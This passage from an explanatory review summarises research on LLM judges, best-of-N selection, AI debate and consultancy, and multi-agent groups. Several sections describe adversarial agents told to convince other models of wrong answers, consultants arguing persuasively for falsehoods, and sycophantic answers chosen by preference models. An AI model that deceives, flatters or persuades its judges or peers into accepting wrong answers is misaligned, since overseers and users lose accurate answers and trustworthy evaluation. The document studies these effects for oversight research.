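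Judges in these experiments accepted many wrong drafts, but each draft contained both an answer and an argument for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation for the answer. The images included medical scans and charts, and 96 of the 180 proposed answers were wrong.

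The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when given no explanation, 29.7% when given a plain justification, and 28.6% when given step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective than the plain justification, with a rejection rate of 29.9%, and stronger rhetoric didn't make a technique work better. An ordinary explanation can therefore lead a selector to accept wrong answers, even if the selector doesn't favour manipulative language.

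The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, about 12% instead of 23%. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and their ability to tell right from wrong showed no clear average change. They had mainly become more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, so overall accuracy alone does not show most of the change in how they treated wrong answers.

Two controls by Cai and colleagues help explain this effect. They wrote empty explanations that sounded like reasoning but contained nothing about the question, and these made judges slightly more likely to reject answers. They also attached reasoning from a different question, which made all 14 judges stricter. Extra text is therefore not enough to persuade a judge. The explanation has to support the particular answer, as a model's explanation for its own wrong answer usually does.

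Explanations did not make every judge more accepting of wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more of them when explanations were present, although Luna became more accepting on a second set of images. Knowing the answer protected judges only partly. On a set of easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

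Judges rejected 13% more wrong answers when asked to answer the question first, and 25% more when told to be conservative. For a judge that initially rejected 30% of wrong answers, those increases would bring the rate to about 34% and 38%. These gains are far smaller than the remedy achieved on school mathematics, probably in part because the judges could answer only about half of the main questions themselves. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 23 percentage points for one judge to a loss of one point for another.

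### Picking a sound research report

Many drafts in real use are long reports, where one false statement may be surrounded by good work. *Time to REFLECT* tests whether judges notice such flaws in the work of research agents, models that search for sources over many steps and then write up what they find. The researchers took existing runs and had a model insert one fault into each, such as an invented finding or a citation to the wrong source. Two people then checked every altered version. A judge succeeds if it scores the original higher than the altered copy.

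The best judges succeeded on 46% of faults in reasoning, 55% of faults in the use of search tools and 48% of faults in final reports. A judge fails if it gives both versions the same score, so these rates are not comparable with the 50% that guessing would give. Some models scored 0%, presumably because they gave ties almost every time. A tie is still bad for selection because it gives the system no basis for choosing the sound version. For claims that were invented or credited to the wrong source during the search, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 52% of the time.

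Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56% on the steps of a run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 33% to 57% on final reports. Shallow reflection and drifting off topic were exceptions, because a judge may need to see the whole run or report to notice them.

Judges picked out the original less often when it was grouped with four to seven flawed versions than when it was paired with one. The drop was largest for full records of an agent's steps. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because the original has to outscore every flawed version. A judge that chose correctly in half of its comparisons, independently, would score the original above all five flawed versions in a group only 3% of the time. The test is also harder than ordinary best-of-N in one respect, since most of the candidates are flawed by design. But the flawed versions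 are as fluent as the original, so the test is a good way to study convincing errors.

### Cases in which selection keeps helping

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found steady gains, whereas Zhou found almost none. Two small models answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, and one of two judges picked the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers. A larger model then graded the selected answers, which scored higher than single answers in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of drafts. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four drafts to 17.2 with 40, with no sign of over-optimisation.

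The judge and the grader used the same standard, which matters a good deal in interpreting this result. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should say or avoid. The judge saw the rubric when choosing, and a separate model used the same rubric to grade the chosen answer.

One explanation is that the rubric gave the judge knowledge of what a good answer contains, much as an answer key would, and the judge used it well. A less favourable one is that selection found answers that covered the rubric's points, and the grader had little reason to penalise errors outside it. Both could be true. It would help to repeat the selection without showing the judge the rubric, and to check the winning answers for false statements that the rubric doesn't cover. Until then, the result supports selection by judges that have a good rubric, and someone asking a chatbot for medical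 advice can't count on the judge having one.

A shared standard can't explain every success. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a selector trained for the task on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A computer can check the answers exactly. On puzzles where only some of the 32 drafts were right, choosing the most common answer failed 24.7% of the time, while the trained selector failed 3.1% of the time.

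### What separates the gains from the failures

Low base accuracy leaves more room for a wide gap, but selection can still work. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model that solved 21% of school mathematics problems in one attempt, below the 27% in Zhou's programming test. The researchers drew 32 answers per problem and used a checker with access to the right answers, then deliberately reversed some of its verdicts.

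| Checker | Accuracy of the selected answers |
|---|---|
| Always right | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |

Every row has the same drafts and base accuracy, so the differences come from the checker alone. Even a 10% error rate in the checker lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by 24 points. When most of the 32 drafts are wrong, a few mistaken approvals can easily outnumber the correct ones. The format checker measured a real property of the answers, but selecting by it was no better than choosing at random.

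The main factor therefore seems to be how well the judge can tell good drafts from bad ones on the same question. Ordinary tests of judges often measure something else. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the shortfall came from ties, which made up two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although some deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures.

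Larger judges choose better drafts in some kinds of task, but not all. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different Zhou) had ten judges choose among ten drafts in mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, achieved about 18% of the possible improvement over the model's default answer, while several judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the results worse than the default. The larger judges helped most in mathematics and instruction-following, but none reliably improved programs. The small judges had scored nearly as well as the large ones on a popular benchmark of judging ability. That benchmark pairs answers from different models, so differences in style can reveal the better one, whereas best-of-N drafts all come from the same model.

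Even a judge that beats chance can make results worse if it overrides a good method. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned sequences of software tools, and the default was to choose the most common plan. Researchers gave a second model the tool specifications and let it overrule that choice. In 181 cases where the most common plan was wrong but a correct one was among the top three, the second model chose the correct plan 90 times, against 66 expected by chance. But overall it overturned correct plans more often than it fixed wrong ones, because the most common plan was often already right.

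An older experiment shows that a judge's preferences matter separately from its ability. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their judge was a preference model that had learned partly from human ratings of helpfulness and was used to train Claude 2. When it chose among up to 32 ordinary drafts, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common as the number of drafts grew. However, the same preference model chose less sycophantic answers when its input included a request for truthfulness.

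Sharma and colleagues then made the task harder by drawing 4,096 answers from a model they had told to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions. For the most difficult misconceptions, the winning answer still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. With an ideal selector that always preferred a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%. Both selectors chose from the same drafts, so the 50-point difference comes from their preferences. For the other 25%, apparently none of the 4,096 drafts corrected the user, so no selector could have helped. More recent evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that sycophancy arises mainly before developers train the model on preferences, so it may already be common in the drafts.

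## Judges who hear one side and judges who hear both

In most of the experiments above, nobody argued against a draft before the judge accepted it. In a debate, an opponent does. Much of the later work on debate between language models builds on an experiment by Khan and colleagues, who used best-of-N sampling to make speakers more persuasive. This made judges less accurate when one speaker argued alone, but more accurate when two speakers argued against each other.

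### A story the judge can't read

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test, and were about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds got right. Each question came with two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The speakers could read the whole story, which the judge could not see.

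Judges therefore depended on quotations. A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, and marked it as verified if the words matched. Model judges at first accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, so the researchers had to rewrite the judges' instructions. They also limited each transcript to 900 words over three rounds, because model judges favour longer arguments. A consultant could use 300 words per argument and each debater 150.

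For each argument, the speaker wrote 16 drafts. GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story either, estimated how likely a judge would be to side with each draft, and the highest-scoring one went into the transcript. In debates, a stock sentence replaced the opponent's argument during scoring, so a draft could be chosen without being tested against a real reply.

| What the judge had | Accuracy, model judge | Accuracy, human judges |
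|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One speaker (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing speakers (debate) | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | probably at least 89% |

The consultancy figure for the model judge is worse than it looks. Half of the consultants argued for wrong answers, so

accuracy = ½ × (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

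The model judge's accuracy of 54% means that it accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For the human judges, the difference was 56 points. In a debate, a judge who accepts the wrong answer also rejects the right one. The model judge sided with the wrong speaker 24% of the time, and people did so 12% of the time.

The human results come from 21 paid judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Each judge could question the speakers between rounds in some sessions but not in others. In debates, being able to ask questions made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

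### How selection affected each side

In consultancy, selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and selection raises these figures to 95% and 80%. Both kinds of consultant become more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy falls from 65% to 57.5%. These numbers are invented, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the number of drafts.

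They suggest that developers' training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones, so the arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. Some of their other measurements support this. In debates, the 16 drafts for a wrong answer varied more in persuasiveness than the 16 for a correct answer, and selection helps most when drafts vary most. Models assigned a wrong answer also tended to concede, even when told not to. A draft that concedes will score badly, so selection probably removes it. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from losing these concessions, which had made the judge's task easier.

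For debate, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different numbers of drafts or with help from a model that criticised their arguments. They rated the debaters as chess players are rated:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

With 16 drafts each, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo −60, so the formula predicts GPT-4-Turbo would win 76% of their debates. Each debater also received separate ratings for arguing correct and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

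Much of this trend reflects differences between models, because the choice of model affected a debater's rating more than the number of drafts did. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat its single-draft version 77% of the time. The expected rate would be 94% if the judge shared the preferences of the selector that picked the best draft. The actual rate was probably lower because the two debaters defend different answers and the stronger side often wins anyway. GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing beyond eight drafts, since its 16-draft version beat its eight-draft version only 50.4% of the time. But when Khan and colleagues looked only at GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 with best-of-N, accuracy still rose with persuasiveness in debate and fell in consultancy.

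It is less clear that selection helps human judges of debates. People were less accurate when weaker models debated, but this compares different models and does not isolate the effect of selection. In the group's preliminary trials and final test, human accuracy in debates without questioning stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the first trial used no selection. The trials used different questions and, in some cases, different models, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

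### What the opponent contributes

The natural explanation for these results is that an opponent can expose a false claim. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong human judgements. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was withholding it or none existed. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

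In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it hadn't responded adequately to the other side.

Rebuttal seems to matter less than the extra evidence. In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither has seen the other's argument. Model judges were still most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. If refuting false claims were the main benefit, accuracy should have risen once the debaters could answer each other.

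A test of the quotation system supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues compared speakers who could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. In both consultancy and debate, the model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. What the speakers added in their own words helped the wrong side more, so their arguments can't be what made debate work here. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that debate succeeded on QuALITY more because of the verified quotations than because of the arguments.

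This seriously limits what we can learn from the experiment about ordinary questions. The program checks that words appear in the story, a single source that everyone accepts as the authority. Without that check, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. Someone with a weedy lawn who wants to know whether glyphosate kills grass has no agreed text to consult.

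Debate also stopped helping when the judge wasn't missing any information. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard tests, and on nine of them debate was less accurate than asking a single model. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 debaters on general-knowledge questions. On hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case.

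### Nine tasks instead of one

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using 128 questions from each of nine. In three tasks, the judge could not see the article, as with QuALITY. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, nothing was hidden from the judge. The ninth combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

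Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easier to beat than a judge answering alone, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer and face no opposition. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article worked better still. In the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than answering alone, made no reliable difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

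When Kenton and colleagues chose the most persuasive of four drafts, the debater's rating rose but the judge's accuracy didn't change significantly. Four drafts may be too few. The choice of selector may also matter, since Kenton's team used the debating model itself, whereas Khan's team mainly used the same model that acted as judge. When Khan's team switched to a different selector, GPT-4-Base, their gain in accuracy weakened too. In tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage of arguing for the truth also didn't clearly grow with persuasiveness. The claim in the title of Khan's paper, that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers, is therefore best supported on reading tests.

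Kenton and colleagues also cut debates from three rounds to one and again found no significant effect. Their reading of 24 failed debates suggests one reason, which is that judges gain little from corrections they can't follow. In 11 of the 12 failures on a logic task, the judge made a logical error, and often the losing debater had already identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### Speakers with a view of their own

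The speakers described so far argued for assigned answers. In the open-role runs of Kenton and colleagues, the speaker argued for its own answer. That answer was correct for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

A judge who heard only this speaker was about equally convinced whether the speaker was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers, but also led it to reject more right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, the judge's overall accuracy was higher without an opponent.

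Suppose, for example, that a speaker answers 88 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer is also right on 88. If an opponent helps the judge catch 6 of the 12 errors but also persuades the judge to reject 8 correct answers, the judge is right on 86. Accuracy falls slightly, but the judge accepts half as many wrong answers. Which judge is better depends on how much more harm it does to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The opponent may well be worth having where a wrong answer could be dangerous.

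In the reading tests, the model usually believes the correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether correctness or belief makes an argument persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated the two by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. The models then argued both for and against their views, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

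All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, in both consultancy and debate. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the author's view, it rated those against the author's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe may take more elaborate argument, as lying does for people. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. Most models would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and the four debaters seem to have ranked moral rules similarly. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a given question in about 78% of consultancy trials and 85% of debate trials, whoever was arguing. A debater defending its own view would then often win,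 even with a weaker argument, because the judge already preferred that side.

If that explanation is right, the result isn't good evidence that lies are hard to tell convincingly. Debate would also give little protection against a mistake that the speaker and judge share, a problem Zhou encountered when models judged programs. The study can't settle this because it has no correct answers against which to measure the judge's accuracy.

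Carro and colleagues found that when debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues had found no such effect on accuracy, but their questions had right answers. Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after describing the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view. The models often argued for that view instead of their own, but rarely did so without the description. Letting a model choose its side therefore doesn't guarantee that it will defend its own view.

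### Choosing the answer as well as the argument

In all these debates, the two answers were fixed, so selection could only change how well a speaker defended them. In ordinary best-of-N, selection also decides which answer the user gets. Arcadia Alignment studied this case in 2026 with 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical statements from miniF2F to be proved in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right on 5% to 60% of attempts.

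For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 proposed solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The resulting tree contained about 52,500 texts and cost about $500. Sonnet had to argue in every critique that the solution was wrong and defend the solution in every rebuttal, whether or not it was correct. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each complete exchange with a single word, "yes" or "no". The judge's score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

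The researchers then work backwards through the tree to make the selection. For each solution, they calculate the average score it would receive if the critic drew m critiques and kept the most damaging one. They apply best-of-n to the solutions, using these averages as scores. With m = 1, the critic isn't optimised and the score is the average over all 50 critiques.

Suppose the judge gives solution A a score of 0.9 and solution B 0.7 before any critique. Three critiques reduce A's score to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and B's to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Without a critic, the system chooses A. If it averages the scores after critique, it narrowly chooses B, by 0.57 to 0.53. The margin grows to 0.5 against 0.1 if it uses only the most damaging critique of each solution.

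The main outcome was proposer accuracy, the share of selected solutions that were correct. The earlier debate studies measured the judge's accuracy instead. A judge that is often wrong about individual solutions can still select well if it tends to score the correct ones higher.

| Questions | Selecting with the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
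| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| miniF2F in Lean | Signs of over-optimisation | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |

On the programming problems, increasing the number of proposals from one to 20 made the judge more likely to approve the chosen program, but made that program less likely to be correct. A critic reversed this by lowering the judge's scores for convincing but faulty programs. On the grid puzzles, choosing from more proposals helped even without a critic, so a weak judge isn't always a bad selector.

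More text can't explain all of debate's gains. Arcadia Alignment let Sonnet use as many tokens to reason before proposing a solution as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the Lean proofs.

The rebuttal round on Lean proofs is the clearest case here of an added argument doing harm. It made the judge more willing to approve the selected proofs, even though fewer of them were correct. This may be because a Lean proof can fail over a detail, such as the exact form of a theorem in Lean's library, and a confident defence may reassure a judge who can't look the theorem up. That would fit the reading tests, where speakers' own words helped the wrong side unless the judge could check them.

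### Stronger critics

Arcadia Alignment could detect no overall benefit to the judge from a critic that picks its most damaging attack, compared with an ordinary critic, with or without a rebuttal. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly where finding a counterexample was just within the model's ability. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find one, and optimising the critic made the results worse.

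One published example shows how little a critique's persuasiveness can depend on its correctness. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching path. It used a guessed formula that its author had checked against a single case. Two critiques tested the formula on the same small case, a centre with two points attached, where it gives 6. One critique calculated that the true answer was also 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The other calculated 4 and said this refuted the formula, and the judge's score for the program fell to zero.

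Both critiques were wrong, because the true answer is 5. The first step always reaches one of the two points. Each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The second critique was right that the program fails, but its miscalculation would also have made a correct program look wrong. Selecting critics by the judge's reaction does not particularly discourage such mistakes.

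A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the study, separates two benefits of having many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several critiques reduced noise and helped a great deal. Choosing the harshest critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Even the "unoptimised" critic's score was an average over 50 critiques, so a product that requested one critique per answer would probably gain less.

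The experiment did not detect a benefit from stronger critics, but this is weak evidence that there is none. It used only 28 questions, ten of them in programming, and the estimates become less certain as selection from a fixed pool gets stronger. When a critic keeps the best of ten critiques drawn from a pool of 50, the five most damaging ones account for 65% of its choices, so a few unusual texts can decide the result. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that the proposals may not have been selected strongly enough for a strong critic to matter. The broad pattern did hold in a second set of 30 questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time.

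Another limit is that the judge gave one-word verdicts, whereas most people building such a system would let it reason first. The judge answered this way because the method needs finely graded scores, and a reasoning judge questioned only a few times would produce many ties. As a check, the researchers let Qwen reason about the programming problems and sampled its verdict eight times per exchange. The results with a critic barely changed, but accuracy improved when the judge worked alone, so some of the harm in the original test without a critic probably came from forcing the judge to answer at once. The speakers couldn't reason beforehand either, and critics often raised several false objections before they found a real one, so the judge already had reason to distrust them when they did.

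## A misleading agent in a group of models

The judges described so far took no part in the arguments they judged. Developers also build systems in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Each model both argues and judges, usually without being warned that another may be arguing for a wrong answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much damage one dishonest model can do in such a group, and whether best-of-N sampling or extra documents make it more convincing.

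Each group consisted of three copies of the same model, which answered a multiple-choice question over three rounds. In the first round, the members answered independently. In the next two, each member read the other answers and could change its own. The group's answer was the majority's answer. One member, the adversary, received a wrong answer, instructions to convince the others of it, and a reminder in each round to stick to it. The questions came from MMLU (which covers many school and university subjects), a medical test, a legal test, and TruthfulQA (whose questions some people get wrong because of common misconceptions).

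### Telling persuasion from a wasted vote

A dishonest member makes a group less accurate even if it persuades none of the others. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of three honest models that are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are. That happens 64% of the time, a drop of 25.6 percentage points.

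The researchers therefore measured how accuracy changed between the first and last rounds. The adversary votes in the first round too, so the starting accuracy already includes its wasted vote. They also tracked agreement, or how often the other members gave the adversary's answer. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the others are moving towards the adversary's answer, which the researchers read as persuasion. If both fall, something else is lowering accuracy.

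GPT-3.5 clearly showed the persuasion pattern. On TruthfulQA, the group's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 21.6%, while agreement with the adversary rose from 22.7% to 62.8%. Three small open models showed the same pattern on all four tests. GPT-4o was much less susceptible. Agreement with its adversary fell on every test, and accuracy rose on two of them.

Agreement is an imperfect measure, however, because the adversary didn't always follow its instructions. On MMLU, the GPT-4o adversary gave the right answer 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. Honest members who were also right then counted as agreeing with it. Agreement may therefore have fallen partly because the adversary followed its instructions more often, rather than because it became less convincing. There was also no test of an adversary that repeated its answer without giving reasons, so we can't tell how much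 the others were influenced by the argument and how much by the repetition.

### What selection and documents added

Amayuelas and colleagues adapted Khan and colleagues' selection method for best-of-N sampling. A preference model scored each of the adversary's drafts against a stock sentence asserting the correct answer. In a separate test, they instead gave the adversary text already collected from web pages related to each TruthfulQA question.

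The table shows the results on TruthfulQA. All figures are in percentage points, and the changes are from the first round to the last.

| Model | Adversary | Change in accuracy | Compared with plain adversary | Change in agreement | Compared with plain adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | +2.6 | – | −10.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | Best-of-N | −5.0 | −7.6 | −9.2 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | Added documents | +0.5 | −2.1 | +2.5 | +12.9 |
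| GPT-3.5 | Plain | −25.6 | – | +40.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Best-of-N | −32.4 | −6.8 | +30.0 | −10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Added documents | −23.3 | +2.3 | +39.0 | −1.1 |

Best-of-N made both groups less accurate, but agreement with the adversary barely changed for GPT-4o, and for GPT-3.5 it rose by 10.1 points less than with the plain adversary. Agreement should have risen more if the selected arguments had won more members over to the adversary's answer. The arguments may have made members doubt the right answer without convincing them of the adversary's, leading them to choose a third option. The groups may also have started from different levels of accuracy, which the researchers don't report for these runs.

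The scoring method may have limited the effect of selection. Whenever the preference model rated the stock sentence above a draft, that draft scored −100. On a question that the preference model answered reliably, every draft could score −100, which would leave the system no basis for choosing among them.

Added documents had almost the opposite effect on GPT-4o, raising agreement with the adversary by 12.9 points but hardly changing accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the documents slightly weakened the adversary. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have been unable to use the text. The pages may also have supported the right answer, in which case the adversary had to argue against its own sources. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the documents, so it can't show what irrelevant or false ones would do. Later tests that vary retrieval quality are a better guide.

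The sample was also small, at 100 questions run five times. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for comparing two adversaries would be about six points either way even if all 500 debates per adversary were independent. Repeating a question gives less information than asking a new one, so the real margin may be wider. The extra losses of about seven points from best-of-N are therefore suggestive at most, and the differences of one or two points are too small to support any conclusion.

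A larger test with newer models supports the finding on accuracy. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one misleading member in a group with three honest ones and ran each of 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three times. They measured the accuracy of the honest members' own answers, so a wasted vote can't affect the figures.

| Misleading member | Accuracy of the honest members |
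|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Plain | 61.0% |
| Best of ten drafts, using the 2024 method | 57.8% |
| Best of eight drafts, chosen by predicted effect on the listeners | 55.2% |

The 2024 method lowered the honest members' accuracy by about three points more than the plain adversary did. The methods also differed in how much text they produced, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The last row is a cleaner test because the drafts came from the same model, under the same instructions, as the plain adversary's. Choosing the draft with the greatest predicted effect lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on each of five sets of questions.

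Selection therefore seems to make a misleading member only modestly more harmful. The researchers had told one of the three honest members to be extremely suggestible, which may have inflated the effect. Training mattered far more, as it had in Zhou's experiments. A specially trained adversary lowered the honest members' accuracy to 31.9% without selection.

### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

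*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested competing answers without letting the models reply to each other. One model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A third read both and chose one. All three were copies of the same model, and the researchers repeated the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

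They wanted to know how sure the judge was when it chose the falsehood, as well as how often it did so. Their measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR), is

CW-POR = total confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ total confidence in all verdicts

Confidence is the judge's self-reported rating multiplied by the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If the judge rates its confidence at 4 out of 5 and gives its answer a probability of 0.92, its confidence is 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

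Suppose a judge chooses the falsehood on three questions out of ten. If it is equally confident every time, the CW-POR is 30%, the same as its error rate. If its confidence is 0.8 when it is wrong and 0.4 when it is right, the CW-POR is 46%. The measure can therefore rise without any new errors if the judge becomes less confident in its correct verdicts.

Most judges had the lowest CW-POR when both sides had a limit of about 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out details the judge needs, while very long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Above 120 words, the rate climbed again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. But Phi-4 often remained confident when it was wrong, so a judge's stated confidence isn't a reliable sign of error. Most of the judges also did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on its deliberately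 tricky ones.

The experiment doesn't show how much the forceful style contributed to the judges' mistakes. The false answer was always forceful and the true one always neutral, so the judges might have made many of the same mistakes if both sides had written plainly. Also testing forceful true answers and neutral false ones would separate the effect of style from the effect of content.

### Sharing the reasoning behind an argument

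Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can choose whether other models see it. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Zhao mentioned earlier) tested whether a listener model is easier to persuade when it sees another model's reasoning. They used MMLU questions that the listener had already answered correctly. A second model argued for a particular wrong option, and the listener then answered again. The persuaded rate is the share of cases where the listener switched to that option.

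| What the listener saw | Persuaded rate |
|---|---|
| The argument alone | 46.3% |
| The argument and the persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| The argument and meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| The argument and mismatched reasoning from another model | 32.4% |

Sharing the reasoning raised the persuaded rate by 19.5 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to the reasoning's logical coherence, and the drop with mismatched reasoning shows that content matters. But meaningless padding produced 16 of the 19.5 points, so most of the increase seems to come from length. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that empty explanations made judges slightly stricter. The results may differ because the padding here accompanied a real argument, while the judges in the earlier study saw only the empty explanation.

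Reasoning also made listeners harder to persuade. In models that let users turn reasoning on or off, turning it on lowered the persuaded rate by an average of 7.8 points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 29.7 points when the persuader also shared its reasoning. Part of this effect probably comes from the chance to work through the question again, because listeners without reasoning had to reply at once with a single letter. Telling ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less.

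Weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuader's own ability made little difference. This fits the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the 2024 experiment. If this pattern holds more widely, an organisation can protect a group better by choosing strong models as members than by relying on adversaries being weak.

### More rounds, more members and different members

More rounds of debate did not help the group recover. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debate to as many as nine rounds, members who had switched to the wrong answer tended to keep it. Ju and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds of a game in which four to eight honest members had to agree on a number. Between 62% and 66% of groups with a trained adversary had not agreed by the end, compared with 35% to 48% of groups without one. The game had no right or wrong number, so it tests whether an adversary can prevent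 agreement, not whether it can spread a false belief.

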